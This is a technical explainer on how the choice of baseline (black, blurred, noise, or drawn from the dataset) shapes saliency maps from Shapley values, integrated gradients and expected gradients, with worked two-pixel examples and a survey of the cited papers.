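# Choosing the Baseline in Saliency and Attribution Methods

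## What an attribution compares

A saliency or attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. These scores are the attribution. If the features are the pixels of an image, the scores can be drawn over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a network. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a diagnostic model to its prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) mention this medical use as one reason for wanting attributions.

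Current attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical feature rankings). They trace many of these disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see. They write that for one large family of methods, the most consequential choice is often how to define a feature's absence.

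### A photograph and a contrast

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses the example of Inception V4, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset and picks the right class for more than 80% of the validation images. The network correctly classifies photographs of a goldfinch and a killer whale with high confidence. The article uses a method called integrated gradients to make saliency maps showing which pixels mattered, but the maps look odd in places. The goldfinch map highlights parts of the green background, and the killer whale map leaves out the black parts of the whale. The network may really rely on the background and ignore most of the whale, or the maps may be misleading. We can't tell which without first defining what it means for a pixel to matter.

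The output for the photograph is a single number, say 0.95 for "goldfinch", that is not divided among the pixels. Saying that a pixel mattered means that the number would have been different if the pixel had been different, but this has no definite meaning without specifying what the pixel would have been instead. A yellow pixel on the bird's breast may matter a lot if the alternative is black, but hardly at all if it is a slightly paler yellow.

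Explanations outside machine learning also involve a comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Miller's 2019 review of the social-science literature for the finding that people explain an event relative to another that did not occur, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?" Merrick and Taly (2019) applied this idea to attribution in *The Explanation Game*. In their account, the scores explain the output at one input in contrast to the output at other inputs, and existing methods give different scores because they choose different inputs for the contrast.

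The natural alternative to compare a pixel with is its absence. Many attribution methods use mathematics from cooperative game theory, where a coalition still has a value when a participant stays out. But a network with a fixed number of inputs needs a number for every input, so whoever applies the method has to choose numbers to represent absence.

### Kept and replaced pixels

The output under study, f, is usually the score or probability of one class. The input to be explained is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as a photograph of a goldfinch, and the baseline x' = (x'₁, …, x'ₙ) supplies the values that replace removed features. A partition divides the n features into a kept set S and a replaced set, and the hybrid input h(x, x', S) takes its values from x on S and from x' elsewhere. If S holds the bird's pixels and x' is a black image, the hybrid input shows the goldfinch on a black background.

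A method may use one baseline or many. In general it draws x' from a baseline distribution, and the value of a kept set is the expected output when the method keeps only S:

v(S) = E f(h(x, x', S))

Here E is the average over draws of x'. If the baseline is a single black image, every draw is the same, so v(S) is the output for one hybrid input. If N is the set of all features, then v(N) = f(x), because nothing is missing, and v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, is the output at the baseline.

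The formula uses marginal replacement, which draws the replacements without regard to the pixels that remain. Conditional replacement draws values that fit those pixels, much as inpainting software fills an erased region of a photograph with something plausible, so the distribution of the replacements changes with x and S.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts many methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine (such as the probability of the true class, or the loss, which measures the model's error), and how they summarise the effects of removal as a score for each feature. Choosing v fixes the first two. Because v has a value for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of kept features, the summary must reduce these values to the n scores in a saliency map.

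### Two ways to divide the difference

The crudest way to score each pixel is to remove it alone and record how much the output falls. This fails when pixels are redundant. If either of two pixels is enough for the classification, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the classification depends on having at least one of them.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the joint payoff of a game among its players, gets round the difficulty by averaging. Start from the baseline and put in the pixels of x one at a time, in random order, crediting each pixel with the change in output at the moment it enters. The score of a pixel is its average credit over all possible orders:

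φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and the sum Σ runs over every set S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is the number of ways to order n features. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The second bracket is the change from adding i when the features in S are already present.

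Within any one order the changes run without a gap from v(∅) to v(N), so their sum is v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders leaves that sum as it was. With a single baseline,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x').

The scores divide up the difference between the model's output on the input, f(x), and its output on the baseline, f(x'). We can also read them as dividing up f(x) itself, but only if f(x') is close to zero.

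Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions together: the scores have this sum, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes v scores zero, and a weighted sum of games gets the same weighted sum of scores. The proof takes v as given, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways to build v from the same model. Each v has its own unique Shapley value, and the results differ so much that, in their view, uniqueness is no longer a meaningful reason to choose any one of them.

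Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels needs 10,000 calls to the network for a single ordering of the pixels, and there are 10,000! orderings. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs only 20 to 300 calls. It uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which f rises as xᵢ increases and all other features stay fixed.

The gradient at x was one of the earliest saliency methods. Its serious defect is that it can give a score of zero to a feature that changed the output. Take a model with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature's score is zero, even though moving the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Real classifiers also have flat stretches. In the article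 on baselines, the output of Inception V4 for the correct class rose early and then barely changed as a photograph faded in from its baseline.

Integrated gradients collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the explained input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ( ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ ) dα

The variable α runs from 0 to 1. The network receives the baseline at α = 0, x at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. With a black baseline, the blends are darkened versions of the photograph. The integral averages the gradient over these blends, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to x. In the one-input model, that change is 2, and the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. The scores again sum to f(x) − f(x'), this time by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Sundararajan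 and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of blends (500 in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*). If the scores don't sum to f(x) − f(x'), it is a sign that the number of blends was too small.

Parts of the killer whale are missing from the map because of the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ. A pixel with the same value in x and x' scores zero however the network uses it, so black skin scores zero against a black baseline. Shapley values with that baseline also give these pixels zero, since replacing black with black changes nothing. The map is accurate as a comparison between this photograph and a black one, but it does not show everything the network used.

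Two methods can share a baseline and still divide the difference in output differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with explained input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also speculate that the Shapley value's hybrid inputs, which mix features of the input and the baseline, may be very unlike anything in the training data and could therefore produce artefacts. However, the darkened photographs that integrated gradients uses with a black baseline are not typical training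 data either.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, then proves four characterisations of its own. This matters little for the choice of baseline. Completeness, for instance, holds for every baseline, so it cannot help anyone choose one.

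### The general form

A description that covers the choice of inputs explicitly comes from research on the internal parts of language models. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, wanted a precise way to state and test claims that only certain parts of a network matter for a certain behaviour. They call such a claim a hypothesis, and it has four components:

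- a computational graph, which lays out the model's calculation as a network of nodes, coarse or fine as the researcher prefers;
- a measure of dissimilarity δ between two outputs, such as the absolute difference between two numbers;
- a set S of important nodes;
- a joint distribution D over pairs (x, x'), where x is an explained input and x' a counterfactual input to set against it.

To test the hypothesis, one runs the model on both inputs and records the value of every node. One then runs it on x again, but gives each node outside S the value that it had on x'. If those nodes really are unimportant, the output should stay the same. With f_S(x, x') for the output of this patched run, the "average unexplained effect" is

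AUE(S) = E δ( f(x), f_S(x, x') )

where the average E runs over pairs from D. A value of zero means that the important nodes account for the output on their own. (The full method works with paths through the graph, so that a node can be important by one route and unimportant by another. Nodes are enough here.)

The formalism does not restrict the choice of D. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several sources for the counterfactual input: another example from the same dataset, a transformed or corrupted copy of x, the dataset mean, or all zeros. They insist that the researcher state the choice, because they define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and a hypothesis that holds on one dataset may fail on another.

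Their paper deals with transformers, the architecture behind language models, and does not discuss saliency maps for images. But ordinary image saliency drops out of the formalism as a special case. For the graph, cut the input into n nodes, one per pixel, and treat the rest of the network as a single node; Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cut a text into tokens in the same way. The important nodes are then the kept pixels, and the patched run is just a run on the hybrid input h(x, x', S). Let D put all its weight on one pair, consisting of the photograph and one fixed blank image. For δ take the plain difference between the two outputs, sign included. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also keep the sign in what they call path patching attribution, a variant that holds one explained input fixed in order to see which paths account for its output. The average now has only one term:

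AUE(S) = f(x) − f(h(x, x', S)) = f(x) − v(S)

If S is empty, the unexplained effect is f(x) − f(x'), the same total that both Shapley values and integrated gradients divide among the pixels. Adding pixel i to the kept set reduces the unexplained effect by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the second bracket of the Shapley formula. A Shapley saliency map therefore averages over a huge number of hypotheses about a single pair of inputs, one for each partition, whereas a path patching experiment typically tests one partition on many pairs. Integrated gradients fits the scheme less neatly because, although it uses the same pair and divides the same total, it has no partition. Each of its blends partly replaces every pixel.

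A set of parts is sufficient if keeping it preserves the output when everything else is replaced. The parts left out may still play the same role as those kept. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the output is a majority vote among identical parts, so any majority is sufficient.

In image saliency, the explained input comes from the data distribution, meaning the inputs on which the model was trained or on which someone wants to explain its behaviour, while the baseline is usually a single blank image. This differs from path patching that draws the counterfactual input from the dataset, where both inputs are ordinary examples. The blank image is a deliberate choice. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) requires the baseline to be neutral at least in the sense that it displays nothing of what causes the classification of the explained input, so one photograph of a goldfinch could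 not be the baseline for another. A baseline that carries no evidence for any output is uninformative, though people disagree about whether a human viewer or the model should be the judge of that.

A hybrid input, such as a goldfinch image with half its pixels blacked out, is off-distribution. It is unlike anything the data distribution produces, so training has not fixed how the model should respond to it.

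### A two-pixel example

Suppose that an image has two pixels, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white). The data distribution contains only two images, (0,0) and (1,1), each with probability ½. We want to explain the output for (1,1) from each of four models: x₁, which copies the first pixel; x₂, which copies the second; the product x₁·x₂, which is 1 only if both pixels are white; and max(x₁, x₂), which is 1 if at least one pixel is white. All four models agree on the data, giving 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1).

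Merrick and Taly give a similar example, with two models that decide whether a removal firm should hire an applicant. One model hires all men, and the other hires only men who are good lifters. The models disagree on the 40% of applicants who are men but not good lifters, so data could distinguish them, unlike the models in the example above. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁·x₂ at (1,1) and note that the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) do not occur in the data if the two features are always equal.

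Take the black image (0,0) as the baseline. With two features there are just two orders, so the Shapley value of the first pixel is

φ₁ = ½ ( f(1,0) − f(0,0) ) + ½ ( f(1,1) − f(0,1) )

and φ₂ follows by swapping the roles of the pixels. For the model x₁ the first pixel brings a change of 1 in either order and the second brings nothing, which gives (1, 0). The model x₂ is the mirror image. For the product, whichever pixel enters first changes nothing and whichever enters second gets the full credit of 1. For the maximum it is the other way round, and the first to enter takes everything. Averaged over the two orders, both come out at ½ for each pixel.

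| Model | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Shapley values (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |

Each pair of scores sums to f(1,1) − f(0,0) = 1, as it must. The baseline itself is not off-distribution in this example, since half of all the data consists of black images. The trouble comes from the hybrid inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. Because all four models have the same outputs at (0,0) and (1,1), the formula for the first pixel shrinks to

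φ₁ = ½ ( 1 + f(1,0) − f(0,1) ).

The attributions differ only because of two outputs that can never be tested with data from this distribution. This may be enough for someone who wants to know which function the network computes, because x₁ and x₂ are different functions and get different scores. But it doesn't settle why the model behaves as it does on the images it actually receives, since the attributions give three different explanations for four models that behave identically on those images.

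## The case for a single uninformative image

The two-pixel example used a black image as its baseline without justification. Sarpong and Commey report that a baseline of all zeros, which for pictures usually means black, is still the default in many implementations. Most of the good reasons for this choice come from the paper that introduced integrated gradients.

### What a photograph adds to nothing

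Sundararajan and colleagues begin with how people assign blame. Someone who blames a house fire on a dropped cigarette compares what happened with what would have happened without the cigarette, rather than with a different cause in its place. For a photograph of a goldfinch, the corresponding baseline is an empty image, and the attribution describes what the photograph contributes beyond it. They consider a black image suitable because it is a valid input for the network and people would intuitively call it an absence of signal.

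A blank baseline also makes f(x') small, so readers can treat the scores as shares of the output itself. If the output for "goldfinch" is 0.95 on the photograph and 0.001 on the black image, the scores sum to 0.949. If the baseline's output were 0.40, the scores would sum to only 0.55, and the map would leave the other 0.40 unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is near zero. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) defines a baseline as an image for which the classifier's prediction is close to zero, with black the usual choice because it often has that effect.

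Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to carry no signal, as well as have a low score, so that whatever stands out in the map is a property of the explained input alone. Tiny, carefully calculated changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but the researchers warn that attributions against such an image may include artefacts of those changes.

Even an unaltered ordinary photograph fails this requirement. Suppose the explained input shows a cat and the baseline shows a dog. The class probabilities sum to 1, so as the dog fades out, its class loses probability and "cat" can gain some of it. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in a picture that contains both animals, where the dog's pixels have non-zero gradients for "cat" because removing the dog changes the prediction. With a dog as the baseline, part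 of the credit for "cat" could go to the area where the dog was, even if the cat photograph shows only carpet there.

A single uninformative image also has practical advantages. A developer who has a network but not its training data can still make a black image. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same map, and maps of different photographs all use the same baseline. With random baselines, as Kapishnikov and colleagues point out, the map changes at every run. Averaging over many draws steadies the map but takes more computation. With 100 blends per baseline, 200 baselines take 20,000 gradient calls, compared with 100 for a single baseline.

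*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) gives another argument, about the images between the baseline and the photograph. If altering a picture accidentally creates a new feature, the network's output may change in response to something that was not in the original. The paper borrows a condition from scale-space theory, the mathematical study of images under progressive smoothing. Moving away from the original must not create new local maxima or minima of brightness, since edges and textures correspond to such extremes. Fading to black meets this condition because each blend multiplies every pixel by the same number, which leaves the bright and dark spots where they were. Fading to random noise does not, because the specks of noise are new extremes. In one of the paper's examples, a noise baseline produced a map for "starfish" with marks away from the animal.

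A black baseline fails a stricter version of the condition, under which existing extremes also can't become more pronounced, because a dark spot gets darker as the whole picture fades to black. But a darkened photograph still contains only shapes that were in the original.

### Pictures and other data

These arguments depend on the fact that a picture can be empty. A pixel value of zero means no light, and Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) note in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* that any image can be built up from a dark one. This intuition fails for the classifier they studied, which separates simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider into signal events, which produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and background events, which come from known processes. The classifier receives each event as a list of quantities such as momenta, masses and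 distances between particles.

They give three reasons why a list of zeros is not a blank event. Some quantities can never be zero, so the list may not describe a possible event. For other quantities, zero does not mean absence. A rotation angle, for example, runs from −π to π, and 0 is as specific a direction as any other. Finally, the list generally does not correspond to a physical object, so comparisons with it are hard to interpret.

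As an alternative, they averaged attributions for each of 5,000 signal events over about 200 background events, roughly 20 from each of ten known processes. They then ranked the features under each baseline, retrained the network on only the top k features, and measured how well it picked out the signal. The rankings from background events outperformed the all-zero ranking for every k up to about 15, and performance had levelled off by k = 12. The all-zero baseline also left the momentum of the lepton (a light particle such as an electron) and the missing energy out of its top features, although the physicists expected both to be high in signal events.

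This is good evidence that the all-zero baseline was worse at finding features that separate signal from background. It is weaker evidence about what the original network used, because a retrained network can use features that the first one ignored. Like the all-zero baseline, the alternative ranked the masses of the reconstructed jets (sprays of particles) among the top five features when all ten background processes counted equally, although these masses hardly help to separate signal from background. They ranked much lower when each process counted in proportion to how often it occurs.

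The physicists also had a natural contrast, since they wanted to know what distinguishes new events from known ones. A dataset of photographs with 1,000 classes has no such obvious background class.

A language network receives each word as a vector of numbers, and no word has the all-zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless found that the all-zero vector works well as a baseline for text. They explain this by saying that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the limiting case of unimportance. This justification depends on how training shapes the vectors, whereas the justification for a black image is mainly that a person sees nothing in it.

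### The usual candidates

Black is one of several images that could count as empty. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compare others on ImageNet photographs and examine the assumptions about missing pixels behind each one. The table includes their candidates and the dataset mean.

| Baseline | What it means for a pixel to be absent | Main difficulty |
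|---|---|---|
| Black | No light | Black parts of an object count as absent |
| White or another single colour | A colour chosen to stand for "missing" | The same difficulty for that colour |
| Dataset mean | The average value, for want of any other knowledge | On ImageNet it is a uniform grey, so grey parts count as absent |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | Loss of detail | Colours and rough layout remain |
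| Uniform noise | Any value is equally likely | Each draw has its own accidental pattern |
| Gaussian noise around the photograph | The value is known only roughly | With little noise, the photograph remains visible |
| Maximum distance | The value furthest from the actual one | The result is a kind of negative |

The maximum-distance baseline replaces each pixel's value with whichever end of its range is further away. A black beetle on a pale leaf becomes a white beetle on a black leaf. This baseline was tried because no pixel in the original can match it, but it still plainly shows a beetle. Sturmfels and colleagues conclude that it does not represent absence, because it contains a lot of information about the original.

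Blurring is closer to what people mean by missing information in a picture. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who had used blur to delete parts of an image. The drawback is that it favours fine detail. A narrow blur changes pixels a lot at an edge or in a speckled texture. It changes almost nothing inside a large patch of even colour, where each pixel is averaged with neighbours just like it, so these pixels get low scores.

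Gaussian noise centred on the photograph gives each pixel a value near its true one. As the spread of the noise grows, with values kept within the valid range, the result approaches uniform noise. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as another image without objects, but they prefer black, partly because it may show edges more cleanly.

The attribution explains something different for each of these baselines. With a black baseline, it explains how the model's output changes between a black image and the goldfinch photo. With a blurred copy, it explains the change between a yellow blur and the photo, and the yellow may get little credit because the blur already contains it.

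### Pixels that match the baseline

The killer whale's black skin scored zero against a black baseline because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, the pixel's difference from the baseline. The most familiar objection to a single-colour baseline is that pixels matching it always score zero. Pixels that nearly match it also score low relative to their gradients. If two pixels have the same average gradient but brightnesses of 0.05 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the brighter one scores 18 times as much against a black baseline.

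Kapishnikov and colleagues show the consequence for a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, the map leaves out the centre of the beetle and marks bright pixels in the background instead. The beetle's black pixels are the same in every blend, while the background brightens around them. The scores must still sum to f(x) − f(x'), and only pixels that change along the path can receive any of that total, so the background receives it.

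Defenders can answer that the method is working as intended, because a baseline defines what counts as missing and missing features should get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that this is central to the definition of a baseline. But black does not always mean that something is missing, and in this photograph it is also the colour of the beetle. Sturmfels and colleagues give a parallel from medicine, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's record shows a level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk.

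How much this matters depends on what the pictures show. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the scores concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. But in skin cancer images, a dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, so a black baseline would give almost no importance to the lesion. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for this reason.

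Changing the colour only moves the problem. As *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) puts the general point, a constant baseline is unimportant by definition, whichever colour it has. The two-pixel example from the previous section shows this at its most extreme. The explained input is (1,1), a white image. If the baseline is white as well, then keeping or replacing a pixel makes no difference, and every hybrid input is (1,1). For the first pixel the Shapley formula gives

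φ₁ = ½ ( f(1,1) − f(1,1) ) + ½ ( f(1,1) − f(1,1) ) = 0

and the second pixel also scores 0. This holds for all four models, x₁, x₂, x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, x₂), and integrated gradients gives the same result because both differences xᵢ − x'ᵢ are zero. The scores are correct as a comparison of a white image with itself, but they are no help to someone who wants to know why the output is 1.

The check for a near-zero output would have ruled out white here, since f(1,1) = 1 for every model in the example. A defender can fairly say that white was never an acceptable baseline, but the choice of colour then depends on the model and the output under study, and no longer on one colour representing the absence of information. For a model with output 1 − x₁, which is 0 for white and 1 for black, the same check would select white. The check also doesn't help with the beetle, because a black image can pass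 with a near-zero score for "beetle" and still hide the beetle's black pixels.

### Averaging over several colours

Kapishnikov and colleagues handle the beetle example by using two baselines, black and white, and combining the scores. A pixel's distance is x from black and 1 − x from white, so its total distance from the two baselines is 1 whatever its brightness. In their example, the combined map marks both dark and bright pixels. The map is also the same on every run and needs only twice as many gradient calls as a single baseline.

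The remedy is less complete than the sum suggests, because the formula uses differences with a sign. The difference is x for the black baseline and x − 1 for the white one. Suppose that the model is linear, so that the gradient for a pixel is a constant w. The average of the two scores is then

½ ( w·x + w·(x − 1) ) = w·(x − ½)

which is exactly the score against a single mid-grey baseline. Black pixels now receive credit, but mid-grey pixels score zero. For a linear model, in fact, averaging over any set of baselines gives the same scores as using their mean. In a real network the gradients differ between the path from black and the path from white, so the two terms need not cancel, but nothing guarantees that a grey pixel will get its due.

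Averaging can also stop the scores from summing to the model's output, f(x). In the two-pixel example, the white baseline contributes only zeros, so the average halves every score from the black baseline. The model x₁ gets (½, 0) and the product gets (¼, ¼). In both cases the scores sum to ½ although the output is 1, because the average output at the two baselines is ½. To keep the total close to f(x), the output has to be near zero at every baseline in the average. Sturmfels and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty with averaging over colours, which is how to choose the colours and justify the choice.

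Using random noise as the baseline avoids having to choose its colours. A single noise image can still match the photograph at some pixels by chance, so researchers usually average the attributions over many. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this procedure but questions its value, since uniform noise is as unlike a network's training images as a black image is. Xu and colleagues regard the averaging as a heuristic fix that reduces the spurious marks but requires more computation. The mean of uniform noise is mid-grey, so for a linear model, averaging over many noise images gives nearly the same attributions as a grey baseline.

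Xu and colleagues propose a different remedy, Blur Integrated Gradients, which changes the path so that the image gradually comes into focus from a heavily blurred copy instead of brightening from black. A pixel's score is the sum, over all levels of blur, of the gradient multiplied by the rate at which the pixel's value changes with the blur. The centre of a black beetle can then receive credit, because a wide enough blur mixes it with the background. Xu and colleagues justify using Gaussian blur with an earlier theorem from scale-space theory, which states that among smoothing filters meeting a few conditions of symmetry and consistency, only Gaussian blur creates no new extremes.

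One of their examples includes a check that does not depend on how the map looks. A network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Blur Integrated Gradients marked the packaging label, whereas integrated gradients with a noise baseline marked the top of the container. The model classified containers of similar shape and colour but without the label as "water jug", which suggests that the label was critical. However, this example is a single photograph, and it compares Blur Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline, not a black one.

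The blur method is presented as needing no baseline, but the user must still choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove all information, so the path still starts from a more or less uniform image. Sarpong and Commey mention another drawback, which is that the scores no longer divide the output among the pixels of the original photograph, because each score belongs to a pixel at a particular level of blur.

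### Adding a constant to every input

The objections so far take for granted that everyone knows which numbers mean black. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when the numbers change but the model's behaviour does not. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It reached an accuracy of 98.3%. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The weights stayed the same. If a neuron in the first layer of the original network computes w·x + b, and m is the constant added to every input (here −1 for every pixel), the corresponding neuron in the second network has the bias b − w·m and computes

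w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The two networks therefore have the same outputs and the same gradients on corresponding images, and one would expect the same saliency maps.

Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks because 0 means black in the first and white in the second. The user has therefore changed the baseline without noticing. In the second network, a digit's white strokes match the baseline and so score exactly zero. When Kindermans and colleagues instead filled the baseline with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is black in both encodings, the maps agreed.

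That result favours a black image over a vector of zeros, but the next experiment revealed a problem with black too. This time the constant they added to every digit was a picture of a checkered box, and they again adjusted the biases so that the outputs stayed the same. With a uniform black baseline, the box appeared in the saliency map. They then made a constant from a hand-drawn cat, small enough to leave the digit visible, and a cat appeared in the explanation of a digit, although neither pattern had any effect on the prediction.

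Shifting the baseline along with the input fixes this. If the first network's baseline is x', the second network's becomes x' + m. The difference between input and baseline is then (x + m) − (x' + m) = x − x', as before, and every blend of the two moves by m, which the second network cancels. The maps are therefore identical for any constant m, including the checkered box and the cat. Xu and colleagues list this property of all path methods as affine scale invariance, which means that the scores stay the same if the baseline undergoes the same shift or rescaling as the features.

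The repair, though, requires knowing what was added. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data beforehand, but concede that this works only if the normalisation counters the particular transformation. They also point out that people would easily spot a cat in the explanation of a digit but might miss a similar distortion in audio or text.

The repaired baseline in the checkered case is a picture of a checkered box. A person sees a pattern in it, but for the second network it is the empty image, because the pattern is present in every input and doesn't help identify the digit. A uniform black image, which looks empty to a person, lacks the pattern this network usually receives. Whether a baseline is uninformative can therefore depend on the network's normal inputs, so inspecting the baseline alone is not enough to judge it.

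### Near zero, neutral and unfamiliar

Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should produce a near-zero output and contain no signal. These conditions are compatible on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A network could give each class a probability of 0.001 on a blank image, so every output would be near zero and no class would be favoured.

The conditions conflict when there are only two classes. If a network divides its probability between "benign" and "melanoma", a baseline with a near-zero score for melanoma must have a score near 1 for benign, so by the model's output it is strong evidence of a benign mole. An image with a score of ½ for each class would be neutral, but the attributions for a confident diagnosis would then sum to only about half the output. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) list such neutral images, along with black images and white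 images, as uninformative baselines, and they expect the best choice to differ between applications.

Even a baseline with a suitable output may be an unusual input. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* argues that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained models, so explanations relative to it seem irrelevant. Blends of the baseline and the input can have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey note that the first part of a straight path from an all-zero baseline may lie outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. In the article by Sturmfels and colleagues, the output of Inception V4 rose in this early part of the path, so most of the credit in those maps came from blends that were still close to black.

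Kapishnikov and colleagues used a simple test to show that a model's behaviour far from the input being explained can affect the scores. They used two-pixel images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and an output that equals 1 when both pixels are 127. They set the output at the other points of a grid to random values between 0 and 0.5, then joined the points into a smooth surface. Near the peak the two pixels matter equally, since a small change in either makes the output drop sharply. Yet for some surfaces integrated gradients gave one of the pixels a score of zero. The unequal scores came entirely from the shape of the surface far from the explained input. Real networks are presumably less erratic than random surfaces, so the test doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

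A defender of the blank image can accept that it is unlike the training data, since measuring what a photograph adds to nothing requires testing the network on nearly empty pictures. Developers can at least check the output on the blank image and along the path from it to the photograph, to see whether the network gives some class a high probability when the picture is dark. But the response to a blank image is of little use to someone who only wants to know how the network tells one real photograph from another. For collision events, Bardhan and colleagues require every baseline to come from the data distribution, and a black image would fail that rule in most collections of photographs.

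## The case for drawing replacements from the dataset

If the baseline for a photograph has to come from the data distribution, it must be another photograph. With only one, the map would partly reflect whatever that photograph happened to show, so supporters of this approach draw many at random from the training data and average the scores. This treats a missing pixel's value as unknown, rather than as a fixed colour, and uses the dataset to supply the values it could have had.

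Random noise also treats the value as unknown, but it draws each pixel separately, while neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that supervised learning already assumes training and test images come from one distribution, so the training images can represent a pixel's possible values. Drawing baselines from the dataset also suits data with no natural blank value. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) does this and gives the example of brain activity, which is rarely flat at zero even at rest.

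### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, expected gradients, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It works as follows:

1. Draw a baseline x' at random from the training data.
2. Draw a number α between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and form the blend x' + α(x − x').
3. Compute the gradient of the output at that blend.
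4. Multiply each pixel's gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

As a formula,

EGᵢ = E [ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ ]

where E averages over both x' and α. If there is only one possible baseline, the average over α is the integral in the formula for integrated gradients, and the two methods coincide.

Expected gradients uses one gradient call for each baseline instead of following a whole path of blends, so 500 calls cover 500 photographs. This makes the scores noisier. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, the scores converged more slowly to their proper total than with integrated gradients.

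Erion and colleagues designed the method for training, where they penalise a network for attributions with unwanted properties, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. One draw per image is enough there because the errors average out over many images. A saliency map of a single photograph needs more draws because its errors can't average out across images. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their maps of handwritten digits.

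The scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output over the data:

EG₁ + EG₂ + … + EGₙ = f(x) − E f(x')

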